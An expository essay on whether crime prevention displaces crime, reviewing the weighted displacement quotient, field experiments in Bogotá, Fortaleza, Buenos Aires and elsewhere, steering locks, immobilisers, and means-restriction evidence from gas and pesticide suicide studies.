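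Sometimes defences fail for reasons that have little to do with offenders. Ekblom thought that the small shop, with its goods behind a staffed counter, had come close to perfect crime prevention. Supermarkets then drove most such shops out of business and put the goods within reach of every customer. Supermarket owners tolerated the extra theft for a while because they sold so much more. New tools can also weaken defences, as the cordless drill did by making it easier to steal cash from phone boxes.

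In the substitution model, learning changes how many acts the measure blocks. Suppose a lock prevents 100 thefts in its first year and then loses half its remaining effect every year. It will prevent about 200 thefts in all, even if no thief switches to another target. A researcher who studied only the first year would correctly report 100 thefts prevented and no displacement, but might wrongly expect another 100 every year.

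Ekblom thought the speed of this decay depended on the offenders, their resources and the pace of social and technological change. It also depends on how quickly defenders can replace their equipment. In the 1990s, half the cars on British roads would still be there ten years later, so a weakness in one model could last a long time. Insurance slows replacement further, since an owner whose insurer pays for a stolen car has less reason to buy a better lock. Uniform defences are also vulnerable, because if every house in a street has the same lock, a burglar who learns to open one can open them all.

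The adaptive version therefore predicts little displacement at first and more later, as new methods spread from skilled, well-equipped offenders to amateurs, so an evaluation that lasts a year or two is poorly suited to detecting it.

One reply is that defenders can learn too. Ekblom wanted designers to plan for upgrades from the start, vary their defences, and get faster reports of how thieves had beaten them. Defenders can also make it harder for offenders to learn, which Clarke suggested was why German steering locks worked so much better than British ones. Germany required the locks on all cars, old and new, which may have broken the cycle of car thieves recruiting and teaching newcomers. In Britain, thieves could keep practising on older cars while they worked out how to beat the locks. Ekblom reported this explanation as speculation, and other differences between the countries might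 account for some of the result.

Barnes likewise argued that if a measure forces only a small change, offenders can learn the new method comfortably and may end up knowing more ways to commit crime than before. He preferred measures that disrupt as much of an offender's routine as possible. He left open whether to introduce them all at once or in quick succession, so that offenders meet a new obstacle as soon as they adjust to the last one.

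It is also unclear how many offenders take part in an arms race. The burglars in St Louis were highly impulsive, and some seemed to overcome their nerves by making themselves stop deliberating. Ekblom admitted that researchers knew little about how offenders develop new methods or pass them on, and that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

An arms race can also end. Thieves who could not get the expensive electronics and expertise to defeat modern alarms had to give up safe-cracking, which had almost disappeared by the end of the twentieth century. Clarke and Mayhew thought that later generations of offenders had stopped considering bank burglary. Barnes wondered whether some of them rob convenience stores instead, which he called "generational" displacement. Clarke and Mayhew would not count this as displacement, and crime statistics cannot show what a young robber would have done if safes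 were still easy to open.

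## Whether crime moves when a place is protected

Researchers have looked for displacement from place to place far more often than for any other kind, probably because police records already show where crimes happened. They compare crime counts from three areas before and after a measure begins. The target area gets the measure. The catchment area is the untreated zone around it, where a blocked offender seems most likely to go. The control area resembles the other two but is far enough away that the measure should not affect it, so researchers can use it to estimate how crime would have changed without the measure.

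### The weighted displacement quotient

In 2003 Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson combined the three counts into one figure, the weighted displacement quotient. If A is the crime count in the target area, B in the catchment area and C in the control area, and 0 and 1 mean before and after, the quotient is

(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The quotient's numerator is the change in the ratio of catchment-area crime to control-area crime, and its denominator is the same change for the target area. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area and rise from 200 to 210 in the catchment area, while the control area stays at 1,000. The numerator is 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01, the denominator is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, and the quotient is −0.25. The target area had forty fewer burglaries and the catchment area had ten more, so a quarter of the reduction was displaced.

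At −1 the catchment area has gained as many crimes as the target area has lost, and below −1 the measure has made things worse overall. A positive quotient means crime fell in the catchment area too, which suggests diffusion. If there is no diffusion and each displaced crime does as much harm as the crime it replaces, the quotient is roughly the displacement rate *D* with its sign reversed. If ten burglaries were displaced into the catchment area and diffusion prevented ten others there, the quotient would be zero.

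The result depends heavily on the control area. Here are the same counts for the target and catchment areas with three different trends in the control area:

| Control area | Burglaries prevented in target | Catchment, compared with trend | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 900 | 30 | 30 more | −1 |
| 1,000 to 1,000 | 40 | 10 more | −0.25 |
| 1,000 to 1,100 | 50 | 10 fewer | +0.2 |

A 10% change in crime in the control area is enough to change the finding from partial displacement to complete displacement or to diffusion. A researcher who uses a poor control area, or none, can therefore get almost any result.

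The quotient also makes sense only if the measure worked. If crime rises in both the target and the catchment area, dividing one positive number by another gives a positive quotient, which looks like diffusion. Small changes can also arise by chance. If burglaries happen independently of one another, a yearly count of around 200 will often vary by about 14, so the ten extra burglaries in the example could easily be noise.

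### What the reviewers counted

Few of the early studies had the data for this calculation. Of the 55 that Hesseling reviewed, only three used a separate control group of the kind described above. Fifteen were one-off case studies, and fifteen compared a single group before and after the intervention. Hesseling accepted each author's conclusion about whether displacement had occurred, and only a few authors had tried to compare the amount of crime displaced with the amount prevented.

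Some of those conclusions are hard to reconcile with the counts. After a police campaign in Washington, D.C., reported offences fell by 4,039 in the city and rose by 1,818 in the suburbs. The researchers concluded that there was no spatial displacement, and Hesseling listed the study as finding none. On a Dutch housing estate, thefts from cars fell by 36, from 41 to 5, while those at another location rose by 58, from 47 to 105. In New York, Press concluded that displacement to a neighbouring area had offset the reduction in crime that 100 extra police officers produced in one precinct. Hesseling's conclusion that no study found complete displacement is therefore doubtful for places as well as for car locks. Displacement can also be overestimated, and Hesseling warned that this will happen if researchers count every nearby rise as displacement, since crime may have been rising there for other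 reasons.

The most quoted figures come from Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They started with more than 200 evaluations of situational measures. In 102 of these, the researchers had checked for displacement or diffusion. Many had checked several times, for instance in different places or for different crimes, which gave 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%.

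The 26% is the share of observations that showed displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that moved elsewhere. Each observation counts equally, whether two burglaries moved or two hundred, so an evaluation with ten observations counts ten times as much as an evaluation with one. The standard of proof was also low. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the studies were too weakly designed to show whether either had occurred. When an observation shows no displacement, the researchers may have had too little data to detect it.

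Guerette and Bowers could estimate amounts only for the 13 studies with suitable data, using weighted displacement quotients. Where displacement occurred, it was partial, and diffusion was slightly more likely. This is better evidence on the size of *D* than the 26% figure, but it comes from about one in eight of the evaluations.

Bowers and several colleagues reviewed police crackdowns, directed patrols and similar tactics in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (2011). Sixteen evaluations had enough data to be pooled in a meta-analysis. Crime fell significantly in the target areas. The average change in the surrounding catchment areas was not statistically significant, though it leaned towards diffusion. A 2014 review of measures covering areas larger than a few blocks found 43 studies, none of them randomised, and pooled 20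 of them. It also found a significant fall in the target areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) is the largest of these reviews. Hot spots policing concentrates officers on the few corners or blocks where much of a city's crime happens. The review covers 65 studies containing 78 tests, and researchers reported a noteworthy fall in crime in 62 of those tests. The average effect in the 27 randomised studies was smaller but still significant. Where researchers measured crime nearby, diffusion of benefits was more likely than displacement.

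These reviews agree that complete displacement to nearby places is unusual, and none found that crime rose on average around protected places. But several of them include the same evaluations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The averages can also hide large differences between measures. If half the measures displaced crime and half diffused benefits, the average might be close to zero.

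### Two sites in Jersey City

Most of the researchers in these reviews were mainly interested in whether a measure had worked, and checked the neighbouring streets as an extra. In Jersey City, New Jersey, displacement was the main question. The study came out in 2006, and Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2026) have reprinted it as *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*

The researchers chose two sites with a lot of street crime and disorder, where the police then stepped up enforcement, and two neighbouring catchment areas, where the police did not. Observers watched the streets for more than 6,000 twenty-minute periods, and the researchers added interviews and fieldwork. The observations were better evidence than police records because the crimes were mostly drug dealing and prostitution, which have no obvious victim to report them. The catchment areas improved as well, so crime did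 not simply move around the corner. The researchers concluded that the most likely outcome of such efforts was diffusion, the spread of benefits to nearby areas.

They limited this conclusion to drug and prostitution markets. Sellers in these markets, unlike burglars, need customers who know where to find them, so a market may be harder to move than a series of burglaries. The study also had only two target sites, with catchment areas right beside them, so the observers would have missed any dealers who moved across town.

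### Nineteen hundred streets in Bogotá

The strongest evidence against the reviewers' consensus comes from Bogotá, where the city government agreed to a far larger experiment in 2016. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, started with 1,919 of the city's 136,984 street segments (the stretches between two intersections), mostly ones with moderate to high crime. They randomly chose 756 for extra policing. For eight months, officers spent about 92 minutes a day on each of the other segments in the experiment and about 77 minutes more on each of the chosen ones. The researchers also randomly chose 201 segments where city contractors repaired street lights and cleared rubbish, and some segments received both measures.

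The experiment was large so that the researchers could detect small changes in crime on nearby streets. Blattman and colleagues noted that the median study of hot spots policing had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, too few to detect even a large change nearby. They could track 77,848 street segments within 250 metres of the experimental streets, and calculated that they would probably detect a change of 0.02 standard deviations. Researchers in a typical earlier experiment could have missed a change twenty times as large.

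Crime fell by about 0.1 standard deviations on the treated streets under either measure, but neither fall was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for effects on neighbouring streets. Streets that received both measures had 57% fewer reported crimes. Crime seemed to rise nearby, and Blattman and colleagues estimated that the programme increased reported crime across the city by about 1,000 offences, or 2.6%.

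The 90% confidence interval for that total included zero, so the programme may have done no harm. But the interval ruled out a citywide fall in crime of more than 1 or 2%, a limit that Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) put at 2 to 3% when they revised the paper. Either way, the city almost doubled patrols on hundreds of its worst streets and got little or no reduction in total crime.

Counting treated and nearby streets together, property crimes appeared to rise by 1,384, which was significant at the 10% level, and violent crimes appeared to fall by 369, which was not significant. Blattman and colleagues suggested that someone who wants money will respond to a patrol by robbing someone a few streets away. A man in a drunken fight has no plan to carry out elsewhere, so if the police interrupt him, the violence may not move to another street. This explanation fits Cornish and Clarke's view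 of offenders quite well, but it also suggests that patrols may do little to prevent theft overall.

But the numbers don't look much like ordinary displacement. In the worked example, ten burglaries appeared next door because forty had disappeared from the target area. In Bogotá, the researchers' main estimate was that the programme had prevented less than one crime on the treated streets, so there was hardly anything to displace. Perhaps the patrols pushed out a fair number of thieves and the direct estimates were too imprecise to show it, or the apparent increase nearby may be due to chance. A thousand crimes over 77,848 street segments is about one extra crime for every 78 segments in eight months, and a small error in the estimate for each segment adds up to a large one across that many segments.

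### The same streets, a different answer

Zhong (2025) reanalysed the Bogotá data in *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* and got the opposite pattern, with violent crime but not property crime moving to nearby streets.

The disagreement comes from how each analysis tests for an effect. In a standard randomisation test, the researcher keeps the crime counts fixed and reshuffles, thousands of times, which streets are labelled as having extra patrols. If the real assignment produces a stronger pattern than nearly all the reshuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation. But the reshuffling assumes that the patrols had no effect on any street, including the streets that received them. If patrols reduced crime only on those streets, the test could still come out positive, and a researcher might mistake a direct effect for displacement.

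Zhong's test allows for direct effects. He assumed only that patrols don't affect untreated streets beyond a chosen distance. For each reshuffle, he compared only streets that were untreated and beyond that distance under both the real and the reshuffled assignments, because only their crime counts should be the same under both. With this restriction, the test can miss real effects.

Zhong's result for violent crime was only marginally significant, at the 10% level, as was Blattman and colleagues' result for property crime. A different but defensible method can therefore easily make one result significant and the other not. Zhong's failure to find displacement of property crime also doesn't show that there was none. But his reanalysis undermines the explanation that thieves calculate while violent offenders act on impulse, because that explanation depends on property crime moving and violent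 crime staying put.

### Medellín, Fortaleza and Buenos Aires

Medellín, another Colombian city, had already hosted a similar experiment in 2015. Collazos and colleagues identified 967 hot spots there. For six months, police increased patrols at 384 of them, chosen at random, from about an hour a day to at least 105 minutes. The researchers found no significant effect on crime in the hot spots or on streets up to 250 metres away.

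Displaced offenders might have gone further, so Sadeghpour and Hartman (2026), in *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings*, estimated the effect on crime at 50-metre intervals, from 50 metres to a kilometre from a hot spot. They found no significant effect at any distance, either for the overall crime index or for any of the four crimes in it (homicide, assault, vehicle theft and robbery). They thought large displacement within a kilometre was unlikely but could not rule out a small amount. Crimes are rarely recorded at exactly 100 or 150 metres from a hot spot, so they estimated crime at those distances using data from the nearest streets. In their simulations, this method was least reliable close to the hot spot, where displacement seems most likely.

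Sadeghpour and Hartman took their results as support for the view that hot spots policing doesn't displace crime. That reading is generous, because they also found no clear sign that the extra patrols had reduced crime, and offenders have no reason to go elsewhere if a measure doesn't stop them. A trial in which the measure clearly reduced crime would be a better test of displacement.

In 2012 and 2013, police in Fortaleza, in north-eastern Brazil, set up 3,423 surprise roadblocks, each lasting five or six hours, mostly to catch drunk or unlicensed drivers. In *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, Carvalho and Guerra (2025) matched the roadblocks against precise records of when and where violent crimes happened. An average roadblock reduced violent crime in its area by 35%. Crime rose by 6% just after the police left, but then stayed below normal for two or three days, which cancelled the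 rise. Carvalho and Guerra found no sign that violence had moved to blocks within 1.5 kilometres, a far wider area than most researchers had checked.

The police did not assign the roadblocks at random, but Carvalho and Guerra argued that this matters less than usual because the sites were chosen for traffic reasons and not in response to crime waves. That removes one obvious bias, though streets that suit a roadblock may differ from other streets in other ways. They also thought displacement was limited because offenders could not predict where the next roadblock would be. That could be one reason the results differed from those in Bogotá, where the same streets had extra patrols for eight months and offenders had time to learn which ones to avoid. Another reason, which may be as important, is that Carvalho and Guerra looked only at violent crime, so they could not have detected theft moving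 to other places.

After the bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police guards at Jewish and Muslim institutions. Di Tella and Schargrodsky studied 876 city blocks and reported in 2004 that car theft fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, with no appreciable change one or two blocks away. Economists have treated the case as a natural experiment because the government chose which blocks to guard in response to the bombing, not to the level of car theft.

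Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, re-examined the first two months of guarding by comparing the 37 guarded blocks with different sets of unguarded ones. In August, thefts per guarded block fell by 0.035 compared with blocks more than two streets away, but rose by 0.050 compared with blocks one street away. Neither figure was statistically significant. The sign changed because thefts had also fallen one street away, by 0.085 compared with the more distant blocks. If that fall was diffusion, anyone who used those blocks as a control group would have concluded that the guards had failed.

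But I would be wary of the 0.085 itself, a reader might say, since it is larger than the fall on the guarded blocks.

That suspicion is reasonable. By September, the fall in thefts one street away had shrunk to 0.047 and was no longer statistically significant. Thefts two streets away had risen slightly, but that change was not significant either.

Celli and colleagues then estimated the effect without a control group. They used each block's record from before the guards arrived to forecast its thefts for August and September, then compared the forecast with the actual number. Thefts were lower than forecast by 0.049 per guarded block in August and 0.046 in September. This method avoids the error that arises when offenders move into the control area, but anything else that changed in those two months could still distort the result. The forecast also relied on a short record, which began only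 in April.

### Where displaced crime could hide

Many of the earlier studies of hot spots policing used catchment areas that extended only one or two blocks, or about 100 to 150 metres. That distance is sensible if offenders stay close to places they know. But a burglar with a car can drive out of such an area in seconds, and the next good target may be several streets away, as both Blattman and colleagues and Carvalho and Guerra pointed out.

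A boundary that is too tight also spoils the control group by counting places that the measure affected as unaffected. Celli and colleagues simulated this on a map of American counties. With a cut-off of 30 kilometres, they wrongly classed 826 of roughly 928 affected counties as unaffected, and so underestimated the policy's effect.

Drawing a bigger catchment area makes displacement harder to detect. Suppose that all forty burglaries in the worked example moved, but spread out over a district that has 4,000 a year. Even this complete displacement would go unnoticed, because it would raise the district's count by only 1%, and chance alone will often move a count of that size by 60 or more. The only real remedy is to protect many more places at once, as Bogotá did, and even there the researchers could not say with confidence whether total crime had gone up or stayed the same.

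Switches to other types of crime are even harder to find, and only 16 of the 55 studies Hesseling reviewed looked for them. Versteegh studied a Dutch campaign against theft from cars and found that these thefts fell by 25% in the project area and 20% in a control area. He interpreted the fall in the control area as diffusion of benefits. He also found some displacement to bicycle theft, car theft, shoplifting and pickpocketing, which comparing thefts from cars in the two areas would have missed.

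Even the same crime can move somewhere that no catchment area would include. After New York's buses began to require exact fares in 1969, monthly bus robberies fell by 98% on average. Subway robberies, which had been rising by 46% a year, then rose by 92% a year. Other causes may have contributed, but a researcher who checked only the streets along the bus routes would have missed the possible displacement to the subway.

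The best evidence also comes mostly from policing, whereas situational prevention relies mostly on other measures, such as locks. Guerette and Bowers left out evaluations of targeted police tactics, but Braga and colleagues included only police-led measures, and most of the large randomised trials are about patrols. A patrol raises the risk of arrest for any crime on the street, but it eventually leaves. A lock stays in place but protects one target against one kind of crime, and a thief can try the next door without any added risk of arrest. The policing trials can't show whether locks displace more crime than patrols for this reason, or less because offenders find it easier to wait for a patrol to leave than to get past a lock.

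The evidence on physical measures comes mostly from older, smaller studies. Allatt, one of the few researchers who tried to estimate how much crime had moved, studied a British public housing estate of 792 homes after ground-floor security devices were installed. Burglary kept rising, but much more slowly than on the control estates, and attempted burglaries fell. Some burglary moved to two adjacent areas and to privately owned homes on the estate, and other offences, especially vehicle theft, increased. Allatt still concluded that the devices had prevented more crimes than they had displaced.

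## What happens when a means is removed

A steering-column lock locks a car's steering wheel when the driver takes out the key. West Germany and Britain both adopted these locks, but West Germany did so much faster. Its law required an anti-theft device on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961, and gave owners of older ones until the end of June 1962 to fit it. The British government relied instead on an agreement with manufacturers to put locks on new cars, which took full effect in January 1971. Vehicle theft fell in West Germany. In Britain, thieves turned to older cars, and by 1973 the national total of vehicle thefts was 42% higher than in 1969.

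A thief can avoid a patrol by walking a few streets, but if a measure disables a whole class of target or tool, he has to find another kind, or one of the old kind that the measure didn't cover. The British agreement, for example, didn't cover any car already on the road.

### Old cars and new cars

The textbook figures for London, 145 fewer thefts of new cars and 146 more of older ones, are not evidence of complete displacement because they come from samples of a fixed size. In both 1969 and 1973, Mayhew and colleagues sampled the last 20 cars stolen and the last 20 taken without permission in each of 23 police divisions. Each year's sample therefore contained about 920 cars, so any fall in the number of new cars had to appear as an equal rise in older ones.

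About 21 of every 100 cars stolen in London in 1969 were new. If thefts there grew at the national rate, there were 142 in 1973 for every 100 in 1969, and about 7 of those 142 were of new cars. Thefts of new cars had therefore fallen by 14, while thefts of older ones had risen by 56. Even if thefts of new cars would otherwise have grown by 42% too, the locks on new cars prevented only about 22 thefts, far fewer than the 56 added among older cars, so something else was driving up car theft. Mayhew and colleagues blamed the locks for only part of the extra risk to older cars.

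The locks protected the cars that had them. Allowing for the number of cars of each age on the road, a new car was about half as likely to be stolen as an older one in 1969, and less than a tenth as likely in 1973. New vans and motorcycles, which had no locks, made up a slightly larger share of thefts than before, so thieves had not lost interest in new vehicles generally.

In 1973, only 37% of London's cars had locks. If a share *c* of cars have locks, a thief who tries cars at random will have to try 1/(1 − *c*) on average to find one without a lock. That is 1.6 cars at 37% coverage, about 5 at 81%, and 100 at 99%, so most of the added difficulty comes from the last few per cent of coverage. Real thieves had an easier task, because British number plates showed roughly how old a car was, which let them pick out an unprotected one without touching it.

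Home Office researchers expected coverage in London to reach 81% by 1980, when casual theft might start to fall. But Mayhew and colleagues warned that high coverage could also make thieves try harder. As unprotected cars became scarce and lost their value, professional car thieves would have more reason to learn to break the locks, which were wearing out anyway. This is the start of the kind of arms race Ekblom described. Thieves might also look for cars on garage forecourts, where the keys were often kept nearby, or get them from hire firms by fraud.

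In *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (1994), Barry Webb reported that vehicle theft in England and Wales never fell after steering column locks were introduced, but its growth slowed. Between 1980 and 1990 it rose from 169 to 204 thefts per 10,000 vehicles, while thefts from inside vehicles doubled. Owners also got back a shrinking share of their stolen vehicles. Webb took this as a sign that the locks had deterred people who wanted a joyride or a lift home, while professional thieves and insurance fraudsters had carried on.

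### How good was the German result?

Motor vehicle thefts in Germany, including motorcycle thefts, fell by 20% between 1960 and 1963. In 1976, Mayhew and colleagues reported a 62% fall in car thefts over the same period, but Webb later found that only the 1960 figure included motorcycles. Nobody can calculate the immediate fall for cars alone, because the German police did not publish separate figures before 1963.

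The longer-term evidence is more encouraging. Relative to the growing number of vehicles, thefts of cars and other vehicles with four or more wheels kept falling throughout the 1970s. Thefts from those vehicles rose sharply over the same years, so the fall in vehicle theft was not part of a general decline in vehicle crime.

Some car thieves in West Germany may have switched to mopeds and motorcycles. By 1980, these accounted for 70% of all motor vehicle thefts there, compared with at most 11% in Britain and the United States. The law requiring locks exempted the slowest mopeds, and Webb thought that some thieves might have switched to them from locked cars. If they did, the law had left out a fairly close substitute for cars. Webb also suggested that the locks might simply have worked badly on motorcycles, many of which the law did cover.

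Differences in lock quality could also explain part of the contrast with Britain. Germany required a central testing facility to approve every lock. London's Metropolitan Police reported in 1971 that traffic officers moving illegally parked cars could defeat many of the British locks.

The United States fell between the two. American manufacturers also fitted the locks only to new cars, starting in 1969, but drivers there replaced their cars faster. By 1974, almost 58% of American cars had locks, but these made up only 45% of the cars stolen. The national theft rate fell immediately and did not start to grow again until 1983. Webb was cautious about attributing the immediate fall to the locks, because thefts from inside vehicles, which steering locks don't prevent, fell at the same time.

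### Domestic gas

Barr and Pease, quoted by Hesseling, pointed out in 1992 that the behaviour criminologists had studied most closely for displacement was suicide, rather than any crime. To save money, British gas suppliers changed how they made domestic gas from the late 1950s, and later replaced it with natural gas from the North Sea. These changes also made the supply much less poisonous and eventually non-toxic. Clarke reported that suicides in England and Wales fell by 35% between 1958 and 1977. Domestic gas accounted for half of suicides in 1958 and almost none in 1977, and the decline followed the falling toxicity of the supply year by year.

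Criminologists were interested because people usually think of suicide as deeply motivated. If some people did not look for another method when one was removed, it is harder to insist that a thwarted car thief must look for one. In *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, Clarke and Mayhew (1988) argued that this was the clearest evidence yet that blocking an opportunity could prevent even a deeply motivated act.

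The case also has practical advantages as a test of displacement. The national suicide total includes deaths by every method, whereas a burglar who takes up shoplifting is recorded under a different category of crime. The change eventually covered the whole gas supply, and the suppliers had not timed it to coincide with any campaign against suicide.

Suicide differs from crime in ways that limit the comparison. A suicidal crisis often passes, so delay alone can save a life, whereas a professional thief will still want money next week. He can also practise, learn from other thieves and sell what he steals. The gas case is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people with a powerful motive will always find another means, but much weaker evidence about people who make a living from crime.

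It is also unclear how much substitution took place. The table compares the fall in suicides by domestic gas with the change in all suicides. The figures for England and Wales come from Clarke and Mayhew, and the others from *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021), a review of 62 studies. The last column is calculated from these figures, and treats gas suicides in England and Wales as having fallen to zero by 1975.

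| Country | Years | Fall in gas suicides | Change in all suicides | Rise in other suicides, as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1963–75 | about 2,290 a year | 2,021 fewer a year | 12% |
| Scotland | 1962–75 | 40 per million people | 9 fewer per million | 77% |
| Netherlands | 1962–73 | 14 per million people | 21 more per million | 250% |

If every extra suicide by another method replaced one by gas, the last column would give the displacement rate *D*. The rate would be low in England and Wales, though it depends on the years chosen. Clarke's figures for 1958 to 1977 imply about 30%. In Scotland, the rate would be high enough to offset most of the fall in gas suicides.

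The Dutch figure cannot be a displacement rate. Other suicides rose by two and a half times as much as gas suicides fell, and each person who switched methods could add only one death to the other suicides. Most of the Dutch increase must therefore have had a different cause. This supports Clarke and Mayhew's explanation, in a 1989 follow-up paper, that suicide was becoming more common anyway in Scotland and the Netherlands, which hid the benefit of the safer gas. But they conceded that their evidence did not refute the alternative, that people had switched methods. An underlying trend could also have hidden displacement in England and Wales. If other suicides would have fallen there without the change in gas, the true displacement rate was higher than 12%.

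Kreitman's *The coal gas story* (1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group in England and Wales and in Scotland as the gas supply became less poisonous. The safer gas very likely caused this fall, but the finding does not show how many people switched to other methods. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* later noted that some substitution had occurred in England and Wales, most clearly among women and younger men. Mayhew and colleagues raised the possibility in 1976 that some people had also made another attempt and survived, because hospitals were getting better at saving patients. This would be benign displacement, since the attempt was displaced but a death was prevented.

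Lim and colleagues compared 13 countries that had made their gas safer. Suicides by other methods rose in eight of them, fell in two and did not clearly change in the other three. The increases mostly occurred between 1960 and 1975, when other methods were also becoming easier to obtain, so Lim and colleagues attributed them to historical trends.

They also tested for substitution across 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides, medicines and other poisons. If countries with larger falls in the restricted method had matching rises in other methods, the slope relating the two changes would be −1. They found a slope of −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14, and concluded that there was no sign of substitution.

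This result is weaker evidence against substitution than it looks. Lim and colleagues used the change in other methods to predict the change in the restricted one, but other methods varied much more from country to country. That unrelated variation would make the slope much shallower than −1 even if substitution were complete. A rough calculation from the spreads they reported puts the slope for complete substitution near −0.2, which is inside their interval. Better evidence comes from the median case in the same review, where suicides by the restricted method fell by 1.18 per 100,000 people and those by other methods hardly changed.

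### Pesticide bans

Recent evidence comes mostly from Asia, where several governments have banned the most dangerous farm pesticides. The review *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (2025) covers nine studies from six countries. Pesticide suicides fell in all nine, by 28% to 92%. Only five of the studies measured total suicides, which fell in four of them. Just one of the nine had a low risk of bias throughout. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) looked at 20 reviews of different restrictions. They also concluded that pesticide bans reduce suicide, although they rated 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality.

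Sri Lanka is the most encouraging example. After a series of pesticide bans, its total suicide rate fell by 56% between 1995 and 2005. After further bans, the pesticide suicide rate fell by 4.3 per 100,000 people between 2011 and 2015, and the total rate fell by 4.0, so increases in other methods offset very little of the decline. Researchers found some substitution over the longer period, but it was small compared with the overall fall.

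South Korea began to phase out its most dangerous pesticides in late 2011, mainly for reasons other than preventing suicide. Pesticide suicides fell from an average of 244 a month in the years before the ban to 81 a month in the twelve years after it, but total suicides averaged 1,120 a month before and 1,121 after (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality*).

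An unchanged total is consistent with complete substitution. Kim and colleagues argued against that reading because suicides by one alternative method had begun to rise in 2008, more than three years before the ban, among people with a different age and sex profile. The ban therefore did not start that rise, though it could have added to it later. Pesticide suicides were also falling before the ban. Allowing for that trend, Kim and colleagues estimated that the ban prevented 10,846 pesticide suicides, a 48% reduction, but their confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to almost 30,000.

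The Korean decline was gradual, steepening over the first three years, probably because farmers and shops still had old stock that the ban on sales did not remove. Lim and colleagues also found that outright bans worked more often than rules restricting purchases to licensed users. They gave a similar explanation for why vehicle-emission standards had less consistent results than changes to domestic gas. Suppliers could make the gas safer for everyone fairly quickly, while the emission standards applied only to new vehicles.

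### Helmets and motorcycle theft

West Germany required riders of faster motorcycles to wear helmets from 1976, and riders of slower ones from 1978. There was no penalty for riding without a helmet, and motorcycle theft did not fall. In August 1980 the police began issuing on-the-spot fines. By 1986 the theft rate had dropped to less than 40% of its 1980 level, and there were about 100,000 fewer thefts a year.

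Germany's helmet law probably reduced motorcycle theft because a thief acting on impulse rarely has a helmet with him, and a rider without one now stood out. A thief who planned ahead could easily bring a helmet, so the law should have stopped mainly joyriders and people who wanted to get home. In *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989) inferred from the size of the German fall that these may have been the majority of thieves. Motorcycle theft had also fallen by 24% in London in the year after Britain's helmet law of 1973.

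They then used Cornish and Clarke's choice-structuring properties to decide where to look for displacement. A stranded youth might take a car, or a bicycle if he had been planning to take a moped. They thought he was unlikely to mug someone for the taxi fare, because he would have to confront a victim and risk a heavier sentence. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000 between 1980 and 1986, about the same rise as in the seven years before the fines. Bicycle thefts rose for two years and then fell, ending more than 50,000 below their 1980 level. Changes in bicycle insurance and better locks may explain part of that drop.

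Even if every extra car theft was displaced from motorcycle theft, only about 6% of the missing motorcycle thefts turned into car thefts. But all other thefts in West Germany rose by 400,000 over the same period, four times the fall in motorcycle thefts. Mayhew and colleagues reasonably cited this rise as evidence that thieves had not become scarcer. The rise was also large enough to hide displacement if the thieves had spread out across many kinds of theft. Mayhew and colleagues thought this implausible, since few other thefts provide transport.

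The motorcycle figures are also relevant to the earlier switch from cars to mopeds in Germany. If the locks had merely moved car thieves to mopeds, those thieves might have gone back to cars once the fines began. Webb found no sign of this, which he thought supported Clarke's suggestion that the locks had broken up a culture of car theft. By 1980, many young thieves would have been too young ever to have stolen a car without such a lock.

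### Cloned phones and forged cheques

Fraudsters in the United States used to clone, or copy, other people's mobile phones and make calls at their expense. In 1996, its worst year, cloning cost as much as $800 million. Phone companies then modified their systems and eliminated cloning. Clarke and his colleagues found no evidence that fraudsters had moved to the next most common phone fraud, signing up for service with false identification.

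The companies could make the change themselves, without waiting for millions of customers to buy a security device. The closest alternative, using a false identity, also required a different skill, because the offender had to deceive the company's staff or get past its checks. But the researchers compared cloning with only the most obvious substitute, and people who cloned phones may have found another use for their equipment.

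Forgery became common in Sweden after people began to pay by cheque, and in 1971 the country required anyone paying this way to show identification. Hesseling reported that forgeries fell without displacement to other crimes. He classed the requirement, along with helmets and domestic gas, as the control of facilitators. But he also cited Lester's 1993 review of restrictions on lethal means of suicide and homicide, which found that some people had switched methods.

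### Electronic immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser prevents a car's engine from starting without the right key. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory on new cars from 1998. The rule left older cars unprotected, so one might have expected thieves to turn to those, as they had in Britain when steering locks became compulsory on new cars.

van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, estimated the effect on protected cars and subtracted any displacement to unprotected ones. The net reduction in car theft was 40%. In an earlier version, *The engine immobilizer*, the estimate was 50%, based on thefts in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. An immobiliser cost about €50, and it took 34 of them to prevent one theft, so preventing each theft cost about €1,700.

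In *Reducing criminal opportunity*, UK Home Office researchers compared car theft in several countries. They concluded that steering locks had slowed the rise in theft but had not stopped it, and they attributed most of the later fall to immobilisers. According to Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, they found that immobilisers did little at first because thieves switched to older cars, but that theft dropped sharply once most cars had one. The search calculation predicts roughly this pattern, although a thief who wants a particular model may have no use for an old car even if it is parked next to him.

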